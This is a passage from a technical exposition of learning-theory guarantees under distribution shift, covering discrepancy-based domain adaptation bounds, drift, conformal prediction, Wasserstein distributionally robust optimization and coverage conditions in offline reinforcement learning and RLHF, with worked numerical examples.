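Total variation covers every event, including those where no hypothesis in H could be wrong. It can also be large when many features each shift slightly. If 1,000 independent, normally distributed features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the total variation distance is 0.89.

The distance in the impossibility theorems, called the discrepancy, considers only events where two hypotheses in H disagree:

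disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

If each rule in H puts a threshold on one of the 1,000 features, whether two rules disagree depends on at most two features. The discrepancy is then at most 0.056, the total variation distance for two features. In the earlier example with odd and even points, the discrepancy for thresholds is tiny, although the total variation distance is 1.

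The 2006 bound by Ben-David and his co-authors, which they and others extended in 2010, uses this distance. To prove it, let h\* be the hypothesis that achieves the joint error λ. If h is wrong on a deployment input, then either h\* is wrong there too or h and h\* disagree, so

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + Q(h ≠ h\*)

≤ R_Q(h\*) + P(h ≠ h\*) + disc(P, Q)

≤ R_Q(h\*) + R_P(h\*) + R_P(h) + disc(P, Q)

= R_P(h) + λ + disc(P, Q).

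The third line holds because h and h\* can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong. Ben-David and his co-authors write the last term as half the H∆H-divergence, which they define as twice the discrepancy. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) omits the factor of 2 from the definition but keeps the factor of one half in the bound, so its printed bound is too strong.

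Enlarging H tends to raise the discrepancy and lower λ. If H contains every possible rule, the discrepancy equals the total variation distance. In that case, λ is 0 as long as a single rule gives all the labels, and the bound reduces to the first one. If H contains only the two constant rules, the discrepancy is 0 for every P and Q, but λ is usually large.

Mansour and colleagues extend the discrepancy to other losses by replacing the probability of disagreement with the expected loss between h and h′. They also prove a different bound. Let h_P and h_Q be the best hypotheses in H for training and deployment. For yes-or-no labels,

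R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + P(h ≠ h_P) + P(h_P ≠ h_Q) + disc(P, Q).

If one hypothesis with a 10% error rate is best in both training and deployment, and the learner finds it, this bound is 10% plus the discrepancy. The bound with λ is 30% plus the discrepancy, because the unavoidable error appears in it three times. Neither bound is always smaller. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also identifies a shared best hypothesis as a case where the bound of Mansour and colleagues is tighter.

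Both bounds apply to a learner that fits the training data without using deployment inputs. Ben-David therefore says such results indicate when domain adaptation isn't needed.

### What unlabelled data can estimate

The discrepancy doesn't involve the true labels, so we can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. If H has a finite VC dimension, so does the family of disagreement events, and we can estimate the probabilities of all these events accurately at once from a large sample. For thresholds on a line, a standard inequality for distribution functions shows that 10,000 inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate the discrepancy to within 0.07, with 99% confidence. Mansour and colleagues prove a similar result for other losses.

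The same approach fails for total variation because the family of all events is too rich. If inputs are continuous, two samples almost surely share no points. The event "the input is one of the observed training inputs" then has frequency 1 in the training sample and 0 in the deployment sample, so the estimated distance is 1 even when P = Q.

A better estimator cannot solve this in general, for the same reason as in the hidden-half example. Suppose P is uniform over a trillion inputs, and Q is either equal to P or uniform over an unknown half of them. The distance is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. But a sample of 100,000 deployment inputs has about a 99% chance of containing no repeats, and a sample without repeats looks the same in both cases. A classifier that separates the training and deployment samples can establish a lower bound on the distance, but the theorem requires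 an upper bound.

Estimating λ requires labelled deployment data, which we can also train on. Tian analyses a learner that minimizes a weighted sum of the training and deployment errors. With n labelled deployment examples and a VC dimension of d, a suitable weighting gives an excess risk of about the smaller of disc + λ and √(d/n), plus the sampling error for the combined data. For d = 10 and disc + λ = 0.05, ignoring constants, the training data improve the guarantee until n reaches 4,000, where the two terms are equal.

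Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, allow a separate weight for each example. They use a labelled discrepancy, the largest value of R_Q(h) − R_P(h) over H, so their bound does not need λ. If the weights sum to 1 and the training examples have a total weight of 1/2, a labelled discrepancy of 0.05 adds 0.025 to the bound. They prove that this term cannot be removed, because some hypothesis in H has a deployment risk that exceeds its weighted error by about that much. The learner might not choose that hypothesis, so the result limits guarantees that cover all of H rather than the performance of a particular learner.

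### Choosing weights to reduce the discrepancy

Mansour and colleagues also reweight the training sample to make its discrepancy from the deployment sample as small as possible. Unlike importance weighting, this doesn't require the density ratio. For thresholds on a line, if no deployment point lies to the left of the first training point, they weight each training point by the number of deployment points between it and the next training point. If the gap with the most deployment points contains 3% of the deployment sample, no weighting can reduce the discrepancy below 3%, and theirs reaches 3%. For general classes, finding the best weights can take a lot of computation.

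They then compare kernel ridge regression fitted to the training sample with the same method fitted to a labelled deployment sample. If H contains the true function and labels don't change, the two losses at any input differ by at most

κσ·√(disc/penalty),

where disc is the discrepancy between the two samples under the squared loss, κ² caps the kernel, and σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. If predictions and labels lie between −1 and 1, σ is 4. With κ = 1, a discrepancy of 0.01 and a penalty of 1, the difference is at most 0.4. With a penalty of 0.01 the bound is 4, the largest possible squared loss. Learners normally reduce the penalty as the sample grows, so this guarantee can become weaker with more data.

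### Aligned representations and the joint error

The bound with λ has inspired many methods that learn a representation in which training and deployment inputs look alike. These methods train a neural network to make both the training error and the discrepancy small, but they do not measure λ.

Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which this fails completely. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no errors on either distribution, so λ = 0 for the class of intervals.

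The representation adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both sets of inputs are now uniform between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two distributions is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment. A classifier's answer at any point is therefore right in one case and wrong in the other, so its training and deployment error rates sum to 1, and a classifier with no training errors is wrong on every deployment input.

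The theorem still holds because the representation lowers the discrepancy for intervals from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1, leaving their sum unchanged. However, the user can no longer detect the problem from unlabelled data.

A difference in label proportions causes a similar problem. Suppose 10% of training examples and 50% of deployment examples have label 1. Any classifier that uses a perfectly aligned representation predicts label 1 equally often in both, so its training and deployment error rates must sum to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. The problem can also occur when the proportions are equal, as in the interval example, where half of the labels are 1 in both training and deployment.

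Such methods have nevertheless worked in many applications. Zhao and colleagues also cite a reported failure to transfer between two closely related tasks, recognizing handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and recognizing digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Without some knowledge of λ, we can't use the bound to tell these cases apart in advance.

### When only an irrelevant feature changes

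If H contains both rules from the red-pixel example, "animal" and "animal XOR pixel colour", the discrepancy is 1, its maximum, because the two rules disagree on every deployment photo and no training photo. The bound is therefore vacuous even for the rule "animal". Arguably, a useful measure of shift should not depend so strongly on a pixel that has nothing to do with cats and dogs.

Part of the answer is that the bound covers every hypothesis in H, including the XOR rule. The warning is correct if nothing excludes that rule, but if something does, we can leave it out of the maximum. Awasthi and colleagues do this with a local discrepancy, which compares only hypotheses from chosen subsets of H. The proof of the bound with λ needs only the disagreement between h\* and hypotheses the learner might return.

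For example, suppose 1% of training photos have a yellow corner pixel, while all deployment photos still do. The discrepancy over H is 0.99 or more. Keeping only hypotheses with a training error of at most 0.1% excludes the XOR rule, and any two that remain disagree on at most 0.2% of training photos. If photos with a yellow pixel have the same distribution in training and deployment, the density ratio is at most 100, so the two hypotheses disagree on at most 20% of deployment photos. The local discrepancy is therefore at most 0.2, and it shrinks further as more data lower the permitted training error.

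This answers the objection only when the training data contain some evidence about the irrelevant feature. If the pixel is always red in training, something else must rule out the XOR rule, such as the limit on the number of features in the theorems of Aaronson and colleagues.

### Slow drift

An additive cap is particularly useful when a distribution changes gradually, because the caps on successive steps add up. If one labelled example arrives at each time step and consecutive distributions differ by at most Δ in total variation, then distributions r steps apart differ by at most rΔ. Bartlett proved learning guarantees for this kind of drift in 1992. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu note in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) that the labels in Bartlett's setting may drift along with the inputs.

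The learner has to decide how far back to look. With the last r examples and a class of VC dimension d, its excess error is of order

√(d/r) + rΔ.

The first term is sampling error and the second is the error from drift. They are equal at r = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3). Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, attribute this rate to Long (1998) and note that it is tight. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 4,600 examples, ignoring constants.

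| Examples used | Sampling error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 4,600 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
| 20,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Collecting examples more frequently reduces the error because the distribution changes less between consecutive examples, but halving the error requires eight times as many examples per unit of time. Adding examples from before the best window does not reduce the error.

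Earlier methods required knowing Δ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal remove this requirement with an algorithm that starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window. At each step, it compares the last r examples with the last 2r, using a discrepancy for the class. If the difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) bounds the sampling error, it accepts the longer window. Otherwise it stops, because a larger difference implies that some distribution in the longer window is more than S(r) away from the current one.

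The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error for any pattern of drift, including long stable periods for which a cap on every step would be too pessimistic. But the proof multiplies S(r) by 21, so even if S(r) were as small as 1/√r, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 44,000 examples from a stable period. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar approach to estimate the current distribution itself, with a sampling error that depends on how complex that distribution is.

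### Prediction sets

Additive bounds also apply to conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels with a stated probability of containing the true one. In split conformal prediction, we compute a fitted model's absolute error on each of n held-out examples. The interval for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval covers the true label with probability at least 90%.

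Suppose the new example comes from Q instead, where P and Q are now distributions of inputs together with labels. For any given set of held-out examples, coverage is an event, so its probability is at most TV(P, Q) lower under Q than under P. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives essentially this proof. If TV(P, Q) is 0.05, a 90% interval covers at least 85% of deployment labels. We don't have to assume covariate shift, because the distance also counts changes in the labels.

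Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow every held-out example to have a different distribution. They give example i a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1 and use a weighted quantile of the errors. Let v_i = w_i/(w₁ + … + w_n + 1). Then the coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ v_i·TV(Z, Z^i),

where Z is the whole sequence of examples, including the new one, and Z^i is the same sequence with the new example and example i swapped. The new example has the remaining weight, 1/(w₁ + … + w_n + 1). In any sequence, the examples whose errors exceed the weighted quantile have a total weight of at most α. If we put the new example in a random position, chosen with these weights as probabilities, its error would therefore exceed the quantile with probability at most α. Each swap changes the probability of any event by at most TV(Z, Z^i), which gives the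 sum.

For independent examples, TV(Z, Z^i) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. For a single shift with a distance of 0.05, this general result guarantees only about 80% coverage instead of 85%. Its advantage is that we can give less weight to examples we trust less.

Under slow drift, we can give an example from k steps ago the weight ρ^k, for some ρ below 1. The loss of coverage is then at most 2Δρ/(1 − ρ), however long the history. For Δ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99, this is about 2%. With equal weights, the bound is nΔ, which is 10% for 1,000 examples and 100% for 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. But giving old examples too little weight makes the intervals wide. At ρ = 0.85, the new example has 15% of the total weight. A 90% interval then includes every possible label, because the method treats the new example's unknown error as infinite.

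Barber and colleagues tested the method on records of electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below the intended 90% for a substantial period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to 90%. If the data don't drift, the weights don't reduce coverage. Users can choose sensible weights knowing only that recent examples are more relevant, but they need numerical caps on the distances to calculate how much coverage they might lose.

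The theorem also holds if we measure the distances between the sequences of errors instead of the full examples. This is another answer to the objection about irrelevant features. If a model ignores the corner pixel and nothing else changes, its errors have the same distribution in deployment and the loss of coverage is zero, even though the distance between the full examples is 1. But we need deployment labels to confirm that the distribution of errors hasn't changed.

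Recent work on prediction sets tries to avoid total variation. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* describes total variation as impractical to estimate without the densities, and derives bounds from the cost of moving one distribution onto the other. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the score used to build the sets changes only gradually with the input. Both papers consider the coverage gap at each level α, and the 2026 paper also averages it over all levels. A small average can hide a large gap at the user's chosen level. For example, the average is 1% if the gap is 10% at a tenth of the levels and zero at the others.

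## A cap on the Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance takes the distance between inputs into account. Suppose every training input equals 0 and every deployment input equals 0.01. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is then 0.01, which is only a centimetre if the inputs are lengths in metres. But the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio has no finite cap, because P and Q have no inputs in common.

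To define it, we imagine turning P into Q by moving probability mass. A transport plan π pairs each training point z with a deployment point z′, so that the first members of the pairs follow P and the second members follow Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E_π‖z − z′‖.

In the earlier example with 1,000 points, moving each odd point one step to the left turns P into Q. If the line has length 1, the Wasserstein distance is about 0.001, although the total variation distance is 1. Conversely, if 1% of the mass moves 100 units, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance is 1.

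A point z can include the label as well as the input. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, add a fixed cost κ whenever a plan changes a label. With κ = 1, a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 means some plan changes at most 1% of the labels.

### The Lipschitz argument

A loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L if moving a point by some distance changes its loss by at most L times that distance. For any plan π,

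R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = E_π[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] ≤ L·E_π‖z′ − z‖.

The left side is the same for every plan, so we can use the cheapest one on the right:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + L·W(P, Q).

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) gives this proof and a version for squared distances, in which the square root of the transport cost replaces W.

The bound is tight in general. If the loss equals z and z can be any real number, moving all the mass up by 0.05 raises the average loss by exactly 0.05. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this fact to calculate the worst-case change in an average outcome without running an optimizer.

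For a learner that minimizes training loss, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, add the sampling error. Their bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the deployment risk is at most the lowest training risk in the class plus

L·W(P, Q) + 24C/√n + 2M·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where M is the largest possible loss and C measures the complexity of the class. With C = M = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 297,000 examples bring the last two terms down to 0.05. As with the other additive limits, more data do not reduce the term for the shift.

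### What the bound requires of the predictor

The bound fails for the usual 0–1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. In the opening example, suppose all labels are 0 and a classifier predicts 1 for inputs above 0.005. Its error rises from 0 to 100% over a distance of 0.01, so L would have to be at least 100. Moving the two points closer together, on opposite sides of the boundary, would require an even larger L.

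We can avoid the jump with a ramp loss. Suppose the classifier computes a score and answers according to its sign. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong answer and falls steadily to 0 as the score moves from zero to a margin γ on the correct side. It is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the error. If the score has Lipschitz constant K and labels stay with their inputs, then

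deployment error ≤ training ramp loss + (K/γ)·W(P, Q).

For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, the score is the distance to the boundary and K = 1. If 3% of training inputs are misclassified or within 0.1 of the boundary, the average ramp loss with γ = 0.1 is at most 3%. A Wasserstein distance of 0.002 then gives a bound of 5%, and a distance of 0.1 gives a bound above 100%, which is vacuous.

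In the red-pixel example, turning a red pixel yellow changes one colour channel from 0 to 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 if nothing else changes. Over this distance, the rule "animal XOR pixel colour" goes from always right to always wrong. A classifier whose ramp loss has L = 0.1 can lose at most 10 percentage points, so a limit on L excludes the XOR rule even though the density ratio has no cap. But such a classifier can have zero ramp loss in training only if every cat photo is at least 20 units from every dog photo, because its score has to move from one margin to the other.

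This argument works especially poorly for deep networks, because the standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a product of 2^10 = 1,024. With a margin of 1, a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 is then enough to make the guarantee vacuous. The network's true constant may be much smaller than this product.

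Adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly to cause an error, show that the true sensitivity can still be high. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attacked image classifiers by changing each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 8/255 (about 0.031). One network had an error of 15.2% on ordinary test images and 54.8% on the altered ones, an increase of 0.396, even though its training included such attacks. If we measure distance by the largest change to any pixel value, the bound can hold for this network only if L is at least 0.396/(8/255), or about 12.6.

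### Training against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) builds the possible shift into training. The learner starts with the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the n training examples weight 1/n, and considers the ball of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. The worst-case risk of a hypothesis is its highest risk under any distribution in the ball:

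R̂_ρ(h) = max of R_Q(h) over all Q with W(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ.

The learner then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case risk over the ball. If the deployment distribution Q is in the ball, the hypothesis's risk under Q cannot exceed that worst-case risk.

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks impossible, but an equivalent formula, the dual form, requires a search over only one number and one point per example:

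R̂_ρ(h) = min over u ≥ 0 of [uρ + (1/n)·Σ max over z of (ℓ(z) − u‖z − z_i‖)].

The multiplier u acts as a penalty per unit of distance. For each example z_i, the right side takes the maximum, over all points z, of the loss at z minus the penalty for moving z_i there. This gives an upper bound for every u ≥ 0. To see why, take a Q in the ball and a plan that moves P̂ to Q at an average distance of at most ρ. The risk under Q is the average of ℓ(z) − u‖z − z_i‖ under this plan, plus u times the average distance. The first term is at most the average of the maxima, and the second is at most uρ. A duality theorem shows that the two sides are equal when u is chosen to minimize the right side.

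Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) used duality to turn the problem into a finite convex program for many common losses. For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues (2018) fix the penalty u and use squared distance as the transport cost. They take gradient steps to move each training input until the penalty for moving it further would outweigh the gain in loss, then update the network on the moved inputs. Every value of u gives an upper bound, so fixing u still produces a valid certificate, but only if the gradient steps find the true maximum. If they stop at a lower point, the calculated risk may be too small. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) notes that the problem is hard to compute outside certain combinations of loss and transport cost.

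### An example with three radii

Suppose each input x lies between 0 and 1, the correct prediction is always 0, and every training input is 0. The loss is the absolute error. The learner can choose between a steep rule, which predicts 5x up to a maximum of 1, and a flat rule, which predicts 0.2 + 0.3x. Ordinary training produces the steep rule because that rule has zero training loss.

For the steep rule, the adversary can raise the loss from 0 to 1 by moving an example to 0.2, at a cost of 0.2u. This is worthwhile when u is below 5, and the dual formula is then

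uρ + 1 − 0.2u = 1 − (0.2 − ρ)·u.

At ρ = 0.1, the best dual multiplier is 5 and the worst-case loss is 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, the best dual multiplier is 0 and the worst-case loss is 1. The flat rule's worst-case loss is 0.2 + 0.3ρ.

| Radius ρ | Worst-case loss, steep rule | Worst-case loss, flat rule | Choice of DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.206 | steep |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | flat |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | flat |

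If all deployment inputs are at 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, and the losses match the middle row. But the distance is also 0.1 if 10% of deployment inputs are at 1 and the rest stay at 0. The steep rule then has a loss of 0.1, while the flat rule still has a loss of 0.23. In this case, DRO with the correct radius chooses the worse rule.

Once ρ reaches 0.2, the adversary can move every example to a point where the steep rule has its largest possible loss. The worst-case risk is then 1, so the bound is vacuous. For each hypothesis, Le and Malick take the average distance from a training input to the nearest point of maximum loss, and they define the critical radius as the smallest of these averages over the class. The averages here are 0.2 for the steep rule and 1 for the flat one, so the critical radius is 0.2. Above it, at least one hypothesis has a vacuous bound, but others may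 still have a useful one, as the flat rule does at ρ = 0.3.

### How large the ball must be

In the example, the sample matched P exactly. Normally it doesn't, so the ball must also allow for the distance between P̂ and P. When the dimension d is above 2, this distance shrinks only at about the rate n^(−1/d), because a new input is typically about that far from its nearest neighbour in the sample. Ignoring constants, a million examples give a distance of about 0.25 for d = 10, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, where d = 784, a million examples give a distance of about 0.98.

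Le and Malick point out that the original guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn needs a radius of this size, since it requires P itself to lie in the ball. Their own theorem requires a radius of only order 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million examples, again ignoring constants. They assume that the data space is closed and bounded, the losses are continuous, the class has limited complexity and the critical radius ρ_crit is positive. Their proof shows that if

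α/√n < ρ ≤ ρ_crit/4 − β/√n,

then with high probability R̂_ρ(h) is at least R_Q(h), for every hypothesis h in the class and every Q within ρ − α/√n of P. The constants α and β depend on the complexity of the class, the largest loss and the confidence level.

The proof works because the sample enters the dual formula only through an average over the examples. For a class of limited complexity, this average is within order 1/√n of its expected value under P, whatever the dimension. Dividing the difference by the price u turns it into a small change of radius:

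uρ + sample average ≥ u·(ρ − α/√n) + expected value.

Dividing by u requires the multiplier to stay above some positive minimum. At large radii the optimal multiplier can fall to zero, as it did for the steep rule at ρ = 0.3, so the argument works only if ρ is limited. The worst-case risk cannot decrease as ρ grows, so a larger radius still covers the same shifts, but the theorem does not cover any shift larger than a quarter of the critical radius, which is 0.05 in the example with two rules.

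The constants can be enormous. For logistic regression, Le and Malick give an explicit lower bound on the minimum price. If the data lie in a ball of diameter 2 and the squared length of the weight vector is between 1 and 5, this bound is about 0.000006. With that value, the theorem requires about 10^25 examples, because α grows with the inverse square of the minimum price. The true minimum price may be higher, and Le and Malick say that the constants could be improved for specific models. Their lower bound for linear regression doesn't contain the exponential that makes the logistic regression bound so small.

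### Balls that reweight the sample

DRO can use other measures of distance to define the ball. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences depend on density ratios, so they are infinite if Q includes an input that isn't in the sample. The adversary can therefore change only the weights of the training examples. *Imagine Beyond!* (2025) describes KL-based DRO as multiplying each example's loss by an adversarial weight, where the weights must average 1. A total variation ball allows new inputs, but the adversary can move the allowed mass to the worst input, however far away it is.

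*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) illustrates the difference with an outlier. Increasing one value in the training data left the KL divergence between the training and deployment distributions at 0.52 and raised the Wasserstein distance from 1.85 to 1.92. The true deployment cost didn't change, but the worst-case cost calculated with the KL ball rose substantially, while the Wasserstein version was robust to the outlier. The KL result rose because the KL ball lets the adversary add weight to the highest-cost example regardless of how far it is from the others.

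Reweighting has a further limitation in classification. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, reports a result of Hu and colleagues (2018) that, for classification loss, DRO with such divergences ranks hypotheses in the same order as their ordinary training risk. With 0–1 loss the reason is simple. The adversary wants as much weight as possible on the misclassified examples, and how much it can put there depends only on their share e of the sample. If the second moment of the density ratio is at most 2, the worst-case error is

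e + √(e·(1 − e)) for e up to 1/2.

The worst-case error is 11% for a training error of 1% and 16% for a training error of 2%. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore selects the same classifier as minimizing the training error. The 11% bound is still guaranteed for every shift of the stated size, but minimizing the worst-case error doesn't produce a more robust classifier.

The more suitable ball depends on the shift. Arjovsky considers the Wasserstein ball a good match for adversarial attacks, which move each image slightly, possibly to where P has no mass. But he argues that it doesn't suit a classifier trained mostly on cows in grass and used on cows at the beach, since beaches and grass are far apart in pixel space.

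The day and night photos have the same problem. The shift moves 40% of the mass from day to night, so if every night photo differs from every day photo by at least 0.3 in some pixel value, the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.12. This is about four times the size of the attack that raised the error to 54.8% in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The factor-B bound is much more useful here, since it limits the deployment error to 5% for a classifier with 1% training error.

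### Robust overfitting

A low worst-case loss on the training sample doesn't guarantee a low one on new data if the radius is too small to allow for sampling error. Liu and colleagues found this problem, known as robust overfitting, in networks they trained with Wasserstein DRO for 200 passes through the data. Accuracy on test images under attack peaked shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, at pass 100, and then declined.

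The proposed remedy lets the adversary first move the examples within a Wasserstein ball and then change their weights within a KL ball, which is meant to account for sampling error. The table gives accuracy under attack for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

| Data and method | Best during training | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
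| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein DRO | 53.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, combined ball | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, Wasserstein DRO | 29.4% | 22.1% | 7.3 points |
| CIFAR-100, combined ball | 29.0% | 23.1% | 5.9 points |

The combined ball does better than ordinary Wasserstein DRO at the end of training, but its best accuracy is slightly lower on both data sets. Someone who could stop training at the right time would therefore do a little better with ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

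Liu and colleagues also prove that the training loss for the combined ball bounds the true risk with high probability. Let N be the number of balls of radius t needed to cover the data space, where t depends on the Wasserstein radius, and let k be the KL limit. The guarantee requires

n > N·ln(4/t)/k.

They acknowledge that N grows exponentially with the dimension, but argue that the condition is more practical than it seems because images vary in relatively few directions, about 26 for CIFAR-10. Even 26 is far too many. If the data filled a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, their settings (a radius of 8/255 and k = 0.1) would give N ≈ 10^39 and require about 10^41 images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the real improvement seen in the experiments.

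### Promised and realized loss

Li and colleagues bound the deployment risk of DRO itself. The radius affects two terms in their bound:

L·max(W(P, Q) − ρ, 0) + penalty(ρ).

The first term covers the part of the shift outside the ball. The penalty is how much the risk of the best training hypothesis rises in the worst case within distance ρ of P. It can be as large as Lρ, in which case the two terms add up to at least L·W(P, Q), no better than the bound for ordinary training. DRO improves the bound only if the best training hypothesis is less sensitive to shifts than L allows.

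They compare the bounds with actual losses in an example without sampling error. The learner chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and its loss on a data point z is |1 − az|. All training points are at z = 1, so ordinary training chooses a = 1. DRO makes the same choice for any radius below 1. They also consider robust satisficing, a method that accepts a chosen amount of training loss and makes the loss grow as slowly as possible as the Wasserstein distance increases. If it accepts a training loss of 0.6, it chooses a = 0.4. The table applies their formulas to cases where all deployment points have the same value.

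| Deployment value of z | DRO bound (ρ = 0.5) | DRO loss | Satisficing bound | Satisficing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The DRO bound is exact once the shift reaches the radius, but DRO has given no more protection than ordinary training. Satisficing does much better than its bound when the shift is large, but its loss is high when there is no shift.

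DRO can also leave the decision unchanged in more practical problems. Suppose a retailer must order stock before knowing demand, and running short costs more per unit than having stock left over. If demand has no upper limit, the worst shift raises demand, which adds the same cost whatever the retailer ordered. The best order therefore stays the same.

For this reason, Li and colleagues restricted the ball to normal distributions with a fixed covariance when they simulated such a retailer with two products. When the size of the shift was known but not its direction, DRO tended to cost less than ordinary training, though not for every direction. In another simulation, they fixed the true shift at 16 units and varied the radius from a third of that to four times as much. DRO's costs rose when the radius was far too large, especially if demand increased mainly for the product that was cheaper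 to run short of, because DRO had stocked up on the other one.

*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a simulation of choosing where to run experiments. Wasserstein DRO had a lower error than the alternatives whenever there was a shift, but a competing method did better when there was none. The simulation gave DRO the correct value of the shift parameter, an advantage a real user would not have.

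## Coverage conditions in reinforcement learning and RLHF

In reinforcement learning, training itself causes a shift, whereas in the earlier examples the shift came from outside the learner, as when more deployment photos were taken at night. The learner produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, or situation. A new policy changes which actions occur and which states follow them. If the data come from an old policy, the deployment distribution Q depends on the policy that the learner picks after seeing the data. Limits on this kind of shift are called coverage conditions because they concern how well the data cover what the new policy will do.

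Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to human preferences, has the same problem. The state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the data are people's judgements of responses from an earlier model.

### Concentrability

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a set of records and can't try actions itself. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The goal is a policy with a high return, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A reward h steps ahead is multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

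Let P be the distribution of state–action pairs in the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define concentrability as the smallest number C_conc for which

ν(s, a) ≤ C_conc·P(s, a)

for every state s, every action a and every distribution ν that some policy can produce at some time step. This is the cap B on the density ratio, applied to all policies at once.

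All-policy coverage requires the data to cover everything that any policy might do, while single-policy coverage requires them to cover only one comparator policy π\*, usually a good one. Suppose a clinic's doctors gave drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to 10%, regardless of the patient's condition. For a single visit, the policy "always B" has a density ratio of 10 and "always A" has a ratio of 1.11, so concentrability, the maximum over all policies, is 10. But if we only want to do at least as well as "always A", the data may only need to cover that policy, whose ratio is 1.11.

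Fitted Q-iteration has a standard guarantee based on all-policy coverage. Q here refers to a value function, not the deployment distribution. A value function estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Each round fits a new function to the observed reward plus γ times the highest value that the previous function gives to any action in the next state. The final policy takes the action with the highest estimated value. Foster and colleagues report that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best return is independent of the number of states and polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), C_conc and ln|F|, where F is the class of value functions.

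The guarantee requires all-policy coverage because errors in the value function matter wherever the final policy leads, and nobody knows in advance where that is. It also requires completeness, which means that an exact update of any function in F gives another function in F. Adding a single function to F can break this condition.

### When coverage is not enough

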